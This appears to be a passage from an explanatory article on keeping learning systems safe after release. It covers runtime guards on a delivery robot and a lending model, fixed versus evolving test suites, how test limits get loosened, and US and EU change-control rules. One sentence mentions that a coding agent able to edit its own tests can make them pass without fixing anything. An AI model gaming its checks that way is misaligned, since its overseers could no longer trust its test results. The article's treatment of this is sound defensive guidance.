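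*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that compares verification tools. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. A lender with a small scoring model could reasonably try such a tool. The robot's region is harder to define, because it is hard to specify every camera image of a steep ramp covered in leaves. A proof about the scoring model also does not cover the software that fills in z.

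### Where enforcement fails

Suppose the robot's guard gets the slope from the same learned camera software that plans the route. After an update, the software reads a 12° ramp as 7°. The planner drives on, and the guard allows it because 7° is within the limit. A separate sensor with fixed calibration would be safer. The test should also show the robot a simulated or real ramp, because a test that sends the guard the number 12 would pass despite the camera error.

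The lender's guard can fail even without any learning. If a company that supplies income records starts using 999999 to mean "not stated", the guard reads this as an income of $999,999 and lets the application through. Testers can find this fault with a stored application only if they put the new code in its record and send it through the whole system.

Some rules are too vague to write as a condition, such as the rule that a customer-service agent must not mislead customers about refunds. A program can block a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one, but it can't list every sentence that might mislead a customer. The company could use a locked language model to check each reply. That model will also make mistakes, so it needs a test suite too.

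The guard's replacement action can also be dangerous. A guard that always stops the robot when it detects a steep slope would leave it in traffic if it was halfway across a road, and wouldn't help a robot already sliding down the slope. Anisimov and colleagues assume that every dangerous position has at least one safe action, and state that their method can't guarantee safety otherwise. Testers should store cases where the guard's usual action could be dangerous, and check what the robot does next.

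A guard's own software can also crash, so the lender has to decide what happens to applications while it is down. Holding them for staff is slow but safe. Approving them on the model's score alone removes the protection, possibly without anyone noticing.

### What a guard can hide

A working guard can hide a decline in the learned behaviour underneath. The guard replaces every forbidden action the system proposes with an allowed one, so the operators see no violations. Anisimov and colleagues warn that shields "may mask catastrophic forgetting".

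The guard can even cause the damage. Suppose the robot chooses the steep ramp, the guard sends it round by the path, and it completes the delivery. If the learning program credits the reward to the robot's original choice, the robot becomes more likely to choose the ramp again. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under this arrangement the system "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". They also consider punishing the original choice, but that doesn't guarantee that the system will stop making it. In both cases the guard has to stay on permanently.

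This matters because guards sometimes fail. Suppose the robots on a campus approach steep slopes 300 times a day. The learned model wrongly drives on in one approach in 1,000, and the guard independently misses one in 1,000. They fail together once in a million approaches, or about once every nine years. If the model deteriorates until it always drives on, a robot goes down a steep slope about every three days. If the model and the guard share a sensor, they may fail together much more often than once in a million approaches, even before the model deteriorates.

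Testers should therefore run the suite on each snapshot twice, once with the guard and once without. The run without the guard should be done in the simulator, or on a real ramp with a rope attached to the robot.

On the stored ramp with wet leaves, a robot carrying 30 kg at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre before its brakes act and another 1.02 metres before it stops. If the robot hasn't begun to stop by 2.32 metres from the edge, the guard takes over, which leaves 30 centimetres to spare.

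| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| March | Decides to stop at 2.62 m, stops 60 cm before the edge | Same result, guard doesn't act |
| June | Decides to stop at 1.50 m, drives over the edge | Guard acts at 2.32 m, robot stops 30 cm before the edge |

June's result with the guard shows that the complete robot still obeys the invariant in this case, so the operator doesn't need to take the whole fleet off the paths that night. The result without the guard shows that the robot has lost behaviour it had in March and now depends entirely on the guard. The operator should hold the June update and look for the cause.

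The robot might also pass a test without the guard and fail it with the guard on. For example, the learned controller might slow down gently on leaves, while the guard brakes so hard that the wheels lock and the robot slides over the edge. When this happens, the guard needs repair, and retraining the robot won't help.

Some systems have used a shield from the start and never learned to avoid forbidden actions. When tested without the shield, they will fail at release and after every update, so a failure alone isn't informative. Testers can still compare the number of failures and the margins with those at release, and they should test the shield more heavily because nothing else enforces the rule.

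Operators can also record how often the guard acts in live use. If it used to act twice a week and now acts 40 times, the model may be getting worse, though a new delivery route past several ramps could also explain the increase. The stored cases help distinguish these explanations because the ramps in them don't change.

Removing the guard doesn't expose every loss either. In a second experiment by Anisimov and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. After ordinary training on a new layout, it chose safely in only 93% of the dangerous positions in the old layout. All its complete runs there were still safe, because they never reached the positions where it would have chosen badly. Testers should therefore start some cases right beside the danger and let the robot find its own way there in others.

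### Training on the test cases

When the robot fails a stored ramp test, the developers may want to add that ramp to its training data. This can be a sensible fix, but the ramp can no longer serve as an independent test. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warn that training directly on stored examples makes a model fit them too closely.

GEM doesn't train directly on its stored examples, but it uses them to constrain each learning step. If the ramp is in GEM's memory, a pass on that ramp mainly shows that the constraint worked. The testers need other ramps to find out whether the protection extends beyond the stored examples.

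Suppose the developers have 40 ramp cases, train on 20 of them and hold out the other 20. The new version passes all 20 training cases but only 14 of the held-out cases. Reporting 34 passes out of 40 would make the robot look better than it is, because only the held-out cases are independent evidence. The developers should not release the update under either count, because any failure breaks the invariant.

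The 20 cases kept out of training also have to differ substantially from the other 20. If all 40 came from one template and differ only in load, the unused cases are nearly copies of the others. It would be better to keep whole types of ramp out of training, such as those with gravel or a bend before the edge.

A test suite can influence the system even if none of its cases enter the training data. Developers might train 50 versions and release the one with the best test results, which partly selects for luck on those cases. Chittepu and colleagues correct for a similar problem, in which repeated checks on the same data can make a solution look safer than it is. Their algorithm sets a stricter limit while it searches for a solution, then runs the final safety test on separate data.

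The same problem can affect a guard. The test cases stay independent of the guard if a programmer writes its rule from the invariant, but not if the programmer keeps adjusting its braking distance until it passes on every stored ramp, because those ramps have then become part of its design.

Fresh cases are fairly easy to create for an invariant, since testers only have to draw a new slope, load and speed from the region. They can keep the old ramp in the suite to check that the repair lasts, as long as they record that the developers used it in training.

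## Revising a suite that is meant to stay fixed

Suppose the robot's operators wrote 300 ramp tests before release and never changed them. Two years later, the robot also crosses footbridges on a second campus. None of the tests involves a footbridge, so even when every test passes each morning, the operators learn little about how the robot behaves on one. But if they keep rewriting the suite to match what the robot does now, they can no longer tell whether it has got worse.

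Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) claim in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that every part of testing has to adapt along with the system, because otherwise the system's behaviour "might elude traditional variants of quality assurance".

### Tests that evolve with the system

In *scenario coevolution*, one program learns a task while another searches for situations, or *scenarios*, in which the learner does badly. The learner trains on those scenarios and improves, and the search then looks for harder ones.

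Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020), in *The scenario coevolution paradigm*, illustrate this with a simulated factory, using an experiment they had described in more detail in *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain* (2019). A robot moves around a floor of 7 by 8 squares. It has to carry five items between workstations in the right order and avoid four obstacles. It earns 100 points for each correct pick-up or drop-off and loses 100 for each collision. Only the positions of the obstacles differ between scenarios. The process has five steps:

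1. A program places the obstacles at random to make 500 scenarios, leaving out any that make the task impossible.
2. It runs the current robot on them. The lower the robot's score, the better the scenario is as a test.
3. It makes new scenarios by mixing obstacles from two old ones, moving an obstacle by one square or occasionally starting afresh. It keeps the 500 hardest and repeats this for 500 generations.
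4. The robot trains once on each of the 500 scenarios.
5. The program goes back to step 2 with the improved robot.

The researchers trained a second robot on random scenarios and compared the two on a separate set of 1,000 random scenarios. Over 10,000 training runs, the robot trained on evolved scenarios scored higher and finished the whole task more often. But the search for hard scenarios takes computing time, and when both robots had the same running time, the advantage in score was slight. When the search ran for only 5 or 10 generations between training rounds, the results were about as good as with random scenarios.

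The evolved scenarios were also useful as tests. The robot trained on random scenarios did much worse on 100 evolved scenarios than on 100 random ones, so the evolved scenarios weren't hard only for the robot they had evolved against. These results come from one small, deterministic simulation, and Gabor and colleagues say the method needs trials in many other settings.

### A reference the learner can't move

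An evolving suite is good at finding weaknesses, but testers can't use its failure rates to compare versions, because the tests change along with the robot. The suite can also stop testing old skills. Once the robot handles a ramp well, the search replaces that ramp with something harder. If the robot later forgets how to handle the ramp, the testers will find out only if the search happens to try a similar one again.

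The 2020 paper has a formal rule for making a suite harder over time, but the rule doesn't prevent a revision from dropping situations that the old suite covered. For every old case, the new suite must contain one that requires at least as much success and at least as good a score. Read literally, the rule doesn't require the two cases to involve the same situation, so one very demanding test on a flat path could replace forty ramp tests. The researchers probably didn't intend this, since their illustration compares suites that cover the same situations.

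Gabor and colleagues also want developers to keep old scenarios that are still valid, and to keep the cases for the final test as separate as possible from the evolving ones. They would allow a system to change less after release than before it, so that it can't easily undo by accident what its developers have approved. If it seems to need a drastic change, they want people to look at it first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of a suite should evolve.

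### A fixed core and a growing suite

Testers can have both by dividing the suite in two:

| | Fixed core | Growing suite |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Stored cases for the invariants | Evolved scenarios, past failures, new places and tests of skill |
| Purpose | Compare every version on the same cases | Find new weaknesses |
| Who can add a case | The invariant's owner | Any tester, or a search program |
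| Who can remove or loosen one | The owner, with independent approval | The lead tester |
| Use in training | None | Allowed, if testers record it |

A forbidden output in either half of the suite should block the update. If the search finds that the robot drives down a ramp with painted stripes, the robot has broken its invariant, even though nobody had stored that ramp. The owner can then add the ramp to the core, which makes the check more thorough without changing what the invariant requires.

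Adding new cases can make a system look as if it has deteriorated. Suppose the robot passes all 300 core cases in May and 310 out of 312 in June, failing two of the 12 new ones. The testers should run the new cases on May's snapshot before attributing the failures to June's learning. If the snapshot fails the same two, the fault was already present in May.

The growing suite also needs pruning. Five new cases a week come to 260 a year, and at 30 seconds each they add more than two hours to the nightly run. The lead tester can drop near-duplicates from the growing suite without weakening the core.

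### Adding cases before something goes wrong

A suite grows in the wrong places if testers add cases only after failures. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chip company Nvidia, criticise developers for repairing models in a similar way. They describe a fatal crash in 2023 in which a car with automated driving features hit a parked fire truck with its lights on. In 2025 the same driving system failed to deal with a parked school bus with its lights on. They suspect that the developers had fixed the fire truck problem but missed the general problem of stopping for public service vehicles when people may be nearby. However, they infer the fire truck fix only from a lack of later reports about fire trucks.

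Their main argument is mathematical. Suppose there are M rare situations that a model can't handle, in K equal groups that each share a cause. One situation turns up at random in each round of repairs. If developers fix only that situation, and succeed with probability p, the expected number of rounds until they have fixed everything is

(M ÷ p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

If developers try to fix a whole group of situations at once, the number of groups, K, replaces the number of situations, M, and p becomes the probability of fixing a group. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in 100 groups, with a 50% chance of fixing a single situation and a 25% chance of fixing a group. The developers then need about 15,000 rounds if they fix one situation at a time and about 2,100 if they fix one group at a time. Most of the difference comes from waiting for the last few rare situations to occur.

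The result depends on the situations in each group sharing a cause. If every situation has its own cause, K is also 1,000, and the group approach takes about 30,000 rounds, twice as long as the simple one. Chang and colleagues also assume that a repaired fault never returns. This is false for many adaptive systems, so a case should stay in the suite after developers fix the fault.

They propose that, before any failures occur, developers use written requirements to map the conditions a system must handle, though they leave open how to build such a map. After the failure on the striped ramp, the robot's testers could start more modestly by writing cases for other things that hide an edge, such as snow, shadows and low sun. Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure needs a quick, specific repair, and that fixing failures one by one may be enough when there are few.

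### How tests become looser

In *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems*, Berglund, Grube and colleagues (2023) studied how tests change at Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes software for autonomous driving. They interviewed nine employees and examined eight tests and six online discussions. The company kept retraining its models, and a retrained model might make a car brake slightly earlier or later than a test allowed. The car could then fail the test even if it still met its requirements.

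Seven of the eight tests allowed some variation in the result. Testers had updated those seven 56 times, and 41 of the updates changed the amount of variation allowed. One nine-month-old test had undergone 13 such changes. The study doesn't report how many changes were justified, so these figures don't show that anyone hid a fault. But a test whose limits change that often is a poor record of what the car used to do.

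Loosening a test does not always fix the cause of its failures. In one discussion, a test kept failing for some employees after the team had widened its limits, because those employees were running it on different hardware.

One of the seven tests was much more stable than the others. Its developers had calculated an acceptable range of braking distances from recordings of a car with high-precision GPS. Testers updated the test once in five months and never changed the range. One test over five months is weak evidence, but the approach makes sense because the limits came from measurements of a real car and not from the model's latest output. Berglund and colleagues conclude that such limits should ideally be absolute, so that crossing one always means something needs attention.

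The models in the study were locked systems that developers replaced. Test limits could change even faster for a system that learns every night, unless someone has to approve the changes.

### When the core may change

A core invariant can still be wrong or out of date. Three kinds of event can justify changing one:

| Event | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware | The robot gets tyres with better grip | Measured stopping distances on the worst surface, with worn tyres |
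| New law | Lenders may count a partner's income | The text of the law and the date it takes effect |
| Mistaken rule | An applicant in the region has a reliable source of repayment | Proof that the recorded reason doesn't apply to people like this |

The owner decides whether to change a test, but someone who isn't responsible for the release date, such as a safety or compliance officer, should also have to agree. Developers can propose a change, but a developer with a deadline has a reason to want a looser test. If the rule affects the public, as the lender's does, the owner should consult people it might harm. The record should keep the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change.

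A run of failures isn't enough to justify changing a rule, because it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the system or in the rule. For example, the robot whose own slope limit starts at 6° and rises by 0.1° a week breaks the 8° invariant after week 20. If the operators decide that the rule is too strict and raise it by 1° each time the robot breaks it, they will have raised it four times by week 54, and the robot will drive down an 11.4° ramp, where it can't stop on wet leaves. Each change will have looked small and the tests will have passed on almost every night, but only because the operators kept changing the rule to fit the robot's behavior.

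A long run of passes is also a poor reason to delete a case. The robot may have stopped at the stored ramp for 400 nights because it has kept the behaviour the case is meant to protect.

A failed test can still prompt a review of the suite, as long as the evidence for a new rule comes from something other than the failure. The learning system shouldn't be the only source of that evidence, since its estimate of the grip on a ramp, for example, may be what has gone wrong. It also shouldn't have write access to the suite, because a coding agent that can edit its own tests can make them pass without fixing anything.

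The old rule stays in force during a review. If the lender suspects it is wrongly refusing some applicants, it can refer them to staff, which the invariant already allows.

### A robot with better brakes

Suppose the operators fit new brakes that act 0.1 seconds after a robot decides to stop, instead of 0.5 seconds. They ask the head of robot safety to raise the slope limit from 8° to 10° so the robots can use a shortcut.

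The limit exists because the robot can't sense in advance whether it has enough grip to stop. On wet leaves at 1.5 metres per second, its braking distance is just under 2 metres at 8° but 4.92 metres at 10°. Those distances already assume the brakes use all the grip available, so brakes that act sooner don't shorten them, and the limit stays at 8°.

The new brakes do affect how far from the ramp the robot has to decide. These are the results for the stored case with wet leaves at 2 metres per second:

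| | Old brakes | New brakes | New brakes, later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edge when it decides to stop | 2.62 m | 2.62 m | 1.82 m |
| Distance before the brakes act | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Braking distance | 1.02 m | 1.02 m | 1.02 m |
| Margin | 0.60 m | 1.40 m | 0.60 m |

The last column can mislead the testers. The robot decides 80 centimetres later than it used to, but its margin is the same as with the old brakes, so an alarm that still uses the old figure does not go off. To avoid this, the testers should run the last approved snapshot with the new brakes and record 1.40 metres as the new starting point. They can then see whether later learning uses up the distance gained from the new brakes.

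Better tyres would be a stronger reason to change the limit. If new tyres raise the friction coefficient on wet leaves from 0.2 to 0.3, the robot can stop within 2 metres on slopes of up to 13°. But tyres wear, and if the coefficient has fallen to 0.25 by the time the operators replace them, the robot needs 1.58 metres to stop at 10° and 2.10 metres at 11°. The owner could therefore approve a limit of 10° once tests on a real ramp confirm the calculation.

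The owner should write the new cases before anyone runs the latest version on them, so that its results can't influence which cases are chosen. A 10.5° ramp might replace the 8.5° one, which the robot is now allowed to drive down. Robots that still have the old tyres keep the 8° limit and the old case, so the operators need two versions of the core until they have replaced the tyres on the whole fleet.

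### Planned changes in US and EU rules

Regulators have a similar problem because they assess a product once, and then it changes. Both the US and the EU let companies describe some changes in advance.

In the US, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer's plan should describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The agency reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that such documents "do not establish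 legally enforceable responsibilities".

A fixed suite would fit well in the plan's validation section. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, one invariant might be that it never reports a scan as clear when half the images are missing. The manufacturer could promise to run test cases for such invariants before every update and state which results would stop its release. It would still need separate evidence that the software is accurate on real patients.

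The EU AI Act has two provisions on "high-risk" systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

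The lender has a loop of this kind, because it sees repayments only from people it approves. A fixed suite would detect when the system starts to approve people with no means to repay, but not when it keeps refusing people with no credit history who could have repaid, because the lender has no fixed answer to test those cases against. Even when a test does find a loop, the lender still has to change how the system learns.

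Article 43(4) requires a new *conformity assessment*, a formal check against the Act's requirements, whenever somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The provider could state what the system may learn and which invariants it must keep meeting, and keep the nightly test results as evidence. A statement that "the model will improve with use" would probably be too vague. The test results would cover only the behaviour in the suite, so the provider would also need limits on overall accuracy and on differences between groups.

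Neither set of high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so independent approval may be the only outside check on changes to the core before release. Changing an invariant can also take a system beyond what its provider described at the start. A lender that redefines "no means to repay" would have to work out whether it needs a new assessment. A lender that expects such a change can describe it in the original documentation, along with the tests the revised system would have to pass.
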